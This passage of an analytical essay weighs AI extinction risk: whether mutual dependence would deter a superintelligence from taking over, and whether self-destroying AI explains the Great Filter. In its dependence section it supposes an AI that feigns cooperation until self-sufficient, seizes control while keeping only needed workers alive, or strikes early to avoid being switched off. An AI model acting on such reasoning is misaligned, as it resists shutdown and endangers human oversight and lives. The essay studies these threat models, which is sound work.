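*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes from our species' long survival that natural causes probably have less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. If survivors of a catastrophe faced a 1 in 87,000 risk each year and took 10,000 years on average to rebuild, they would have a 90% chance of succeeding. A small population on damaged land would be much more vulnerable, and if the annual risk were ten times higher, the chance of recovery would fall to 47%.

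A society that recovered would also regain the ability to build AI, and if any records survived, it would know what happened the last time.

### Would mutual dependence keep the peace?

dnhkng argues that for at least 10 to 20 years a superintelligence would need the human-run chip industry, while people would need AI to manage the economic crisis it had caused. An AI that seized power by force would lose the willing help of skilled workers, and people who restricted AI would be overtaken by rival countries. "Neither party can safely defect", the post concludes. It offers the chip makers TSMC and Samsung as evidence of how much skilled workers know. They use the same lithography machines, but in 2025 TSMC's most advanced production lines turned out more than 90% usable chips and Samsung's only about 50%.

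The argument resembles nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. In one way dependence is the more credible threat, because once the last technician had died, an AI's data centres would fail without anyone deciding to retaliate. In a nuclear war, a government that has just lost its cities must still make that decision, and an attacker may hope it won't retaliate.

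Fearon's bargaining model illustrates how strong the deterrent could be. Suppose that an AI is certain to defeat humanity but has only a 2% chance of outliving it. A war that killed everyone would be worth only 2% of what the two sides are fighting over to the AI, so it would prefer any settlement that gave it more than that. Humans could keep up to 98% despite having no chance of winning.

The AI could instead fight to seize control while keeping enough people alive to run its industry. If it expected that to be worth 0.6, it would accept no less than 60% in a settlement. Its dependence on humans therefore protects people's lives much better than their freedom, and it protects only the people the AI needs. An AI that relied on 30 million workers would have a reason to keep them alive, along with the farmers and others who supported them, but not necessarily all eight billion people.

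The dependence may not be equal either. *The AI Apocalypse Myth* observes that humans can live without AI but AI can't live without humans, and argues that a rational AI would respect this imbalance. But people who can live without an AI are also free to switch it off, and an AI that expects to be switched off may have nothing to lose by attacking. If people came to depend on AI for food and electricity, they would hesitate to shut it down, and the AI would have less reason to strike early. But they would also have given up much of their ability to stop it if it became dangerous.

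Even a strong deterrent would last only until AI became self-sufficient. An AI that understood its position would have strong reason to cooperate until then and to encourage people to automate the industries it depends on. People who foresaw this might prefer to fight first, like the declining power in Fearon's model. Mutual dependence would give both sides time to negotiate, but the terms available to humans would get worse as AI came closer to self-sufficiency.

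Nuclear powers have kept the peace with each other for decades partly because each understands what the other could do to it and wants to survive. A dependent AI might not understand the danger, or might not care about surviving. The deterrent would probably restrain a patient, well-informed AI that expected to be left running, but it would be least reliable for erratic or cornered systems, which matter most to Heninger's argument.

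### Alien civilisations and the Great Filter

If AI often destroyed both itself and its makers, this might have happened on other planets. For more than 60 years, astronomers have looked for radio signals, laser pulses, waste heat from giant structures and other signs of alien technology, and have found none. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that a "Great Filter" stops nearly all matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter could be an early step, such as the origin of life, or a danger that destroys civilisations later.

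Garrett (2024), an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that the danger is AI. Garrett thinks AI develops much faster than the ability to live on several planets, so a civilisation faces AI's dangers while all its members still live on one planet. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and accidentally start a nuclear war, which would end "both artificial and biological technical civilisations". If a superintelligence emerged before such a war, it might kill its makers, for example with an engineered virus.

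He estimates that a civilisation lasts only 100 to 200 years after it starts using radio. The Drake equation gives the number of civilisations now transmitting in our galaxy:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*p × *n*e × *f*l × *f*i × *f*t × *L*.

Here *R*\* is the rate at which stars form, *f*p the share of stars with planets, and *n*e the number of suitable planets around each. Garrett puts the product of these at about 0.1. The next three terms are the share of suitable planets that develop life, the share of those that develop intelligence, and the share of those that develop advanced technology. He takes 0.1 for their product, which he calls optimistic. *L* is the number of years a civilisation transmits. The result is

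*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*,

or one or two civilisations if *L* is 100 to 200 years. A search could easily miss so few. If civilisations transmitted for a million years, there would be about 10,000 of them. But Garrett notes that many biologists would make the middle terms smaller by many orders of magnitude. Our galaxy would then probably be silent however long civilisations lasted, and there would be no need for AI to explain it.

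An AI that killed its makers but survived might spread through space itself, so the makers' deaths alone would not produce silence. Garrett recognises that machines would be especially well suited to spreading through space, and he finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need its makers to survive. These views fit badly with his proposal, because a superintelligence that didn't need its makers could outlive them and fill the galaxy with machines, and astronomers see no sign that any has.

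*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post about unfriendly AI, had already argued that an AI that keeps expanding cannot explain why the sky looks empty. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* had also argued that people would see what such systems had built unless the systems stopped growing first. But there would be nothing to see if an AI destroyed its makers and then failed for lack of maintenance, or if civilization collapsed and the survivors went back to farming.

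Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, presents a similar idea, but starts from falling birth rates. He thinks these may end most civilisations, and that once the makers are extinct, their machines stop working, because machines never become conscious and so remain tools. But plants reproduce and repair themselves with no known consciousness, and a robot factory might too. Whether machines keep working after their makers die out depends on whether they can maintain themselves and whether anything leads them to do so.

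Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates how quickly self-sufficient machines could spread. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, or a thousandth of the galaxy's age. A 10-kilogram probe would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a large power station produces in roughly half a day. Once a civilisation has self-expanding industry in space, Ivliev thinks some expansion takes so few resources and is so useful that at least some civilisations would choose it. Whatever stops civilisations from spreading would therefore have to act before that point, while the machines still depended on their makers.

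A few exceptions would be enough to break the silence. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations close enough to reach us had built dangerous AI, and that each had a 1% chance of producing one that survived and visibly expanded. The chance that none did is

0.99^1000 ≈ 1 in 23,000.

If all of those AI systems had destroyed themselves along with their makers, we would certainly see no sign of them. Among explanations that involve AI and many civilisations, self-destruction therefore fits the evidence far better than survival and expansion. The comparison is less clear if, as Ivliev expects, successful machines expand quietly, using small probes that would be hard to find. He still counts the fact that we have found none as evidence, but nobody has searched more than a small part of the solar system for objects of that size.

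The silence is much weaker evidence that self-destruction is likely. Suppose someone begins with an 80% probability that civilisations are extremely rare, 10% that they are common and produce AI that visibly expands, and 10% that they are common and destroy themselves and their AI. An empty sky rules out the second possibility. The other two rise to 89% and 11%, so widespread self-destruction becomes about one percentage point more likely.

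This result would change under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a disputed principle that a person's own existence is evidence for a universe with more observers like them. SIA favours universes with many civilisations at our stage, and so makes it more likely that the filter lies ahead of us. Katja Grace argues in *SIA says AI is no big threat* that anyone who accepts the principle should become much less confident that an AI will expand rapidly into space. The same reasoning would increase the probability of disasters that leave nothing behind, including a collapse that destroys people and AI together. The rival self-sampling assumption gives different answers depending on whether AI systems count as observers.

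Garrett's explanation also conflicts with Heninger's. If dependence usually led an AI to wait until it could live without its makers, many such AIs across the galaxy would have survived and been free to expand. For AI to explain the silence, dependence would have to fail as a deterrent almost every time, or something else would have to stop both the AI and its makers before the AI became independent.
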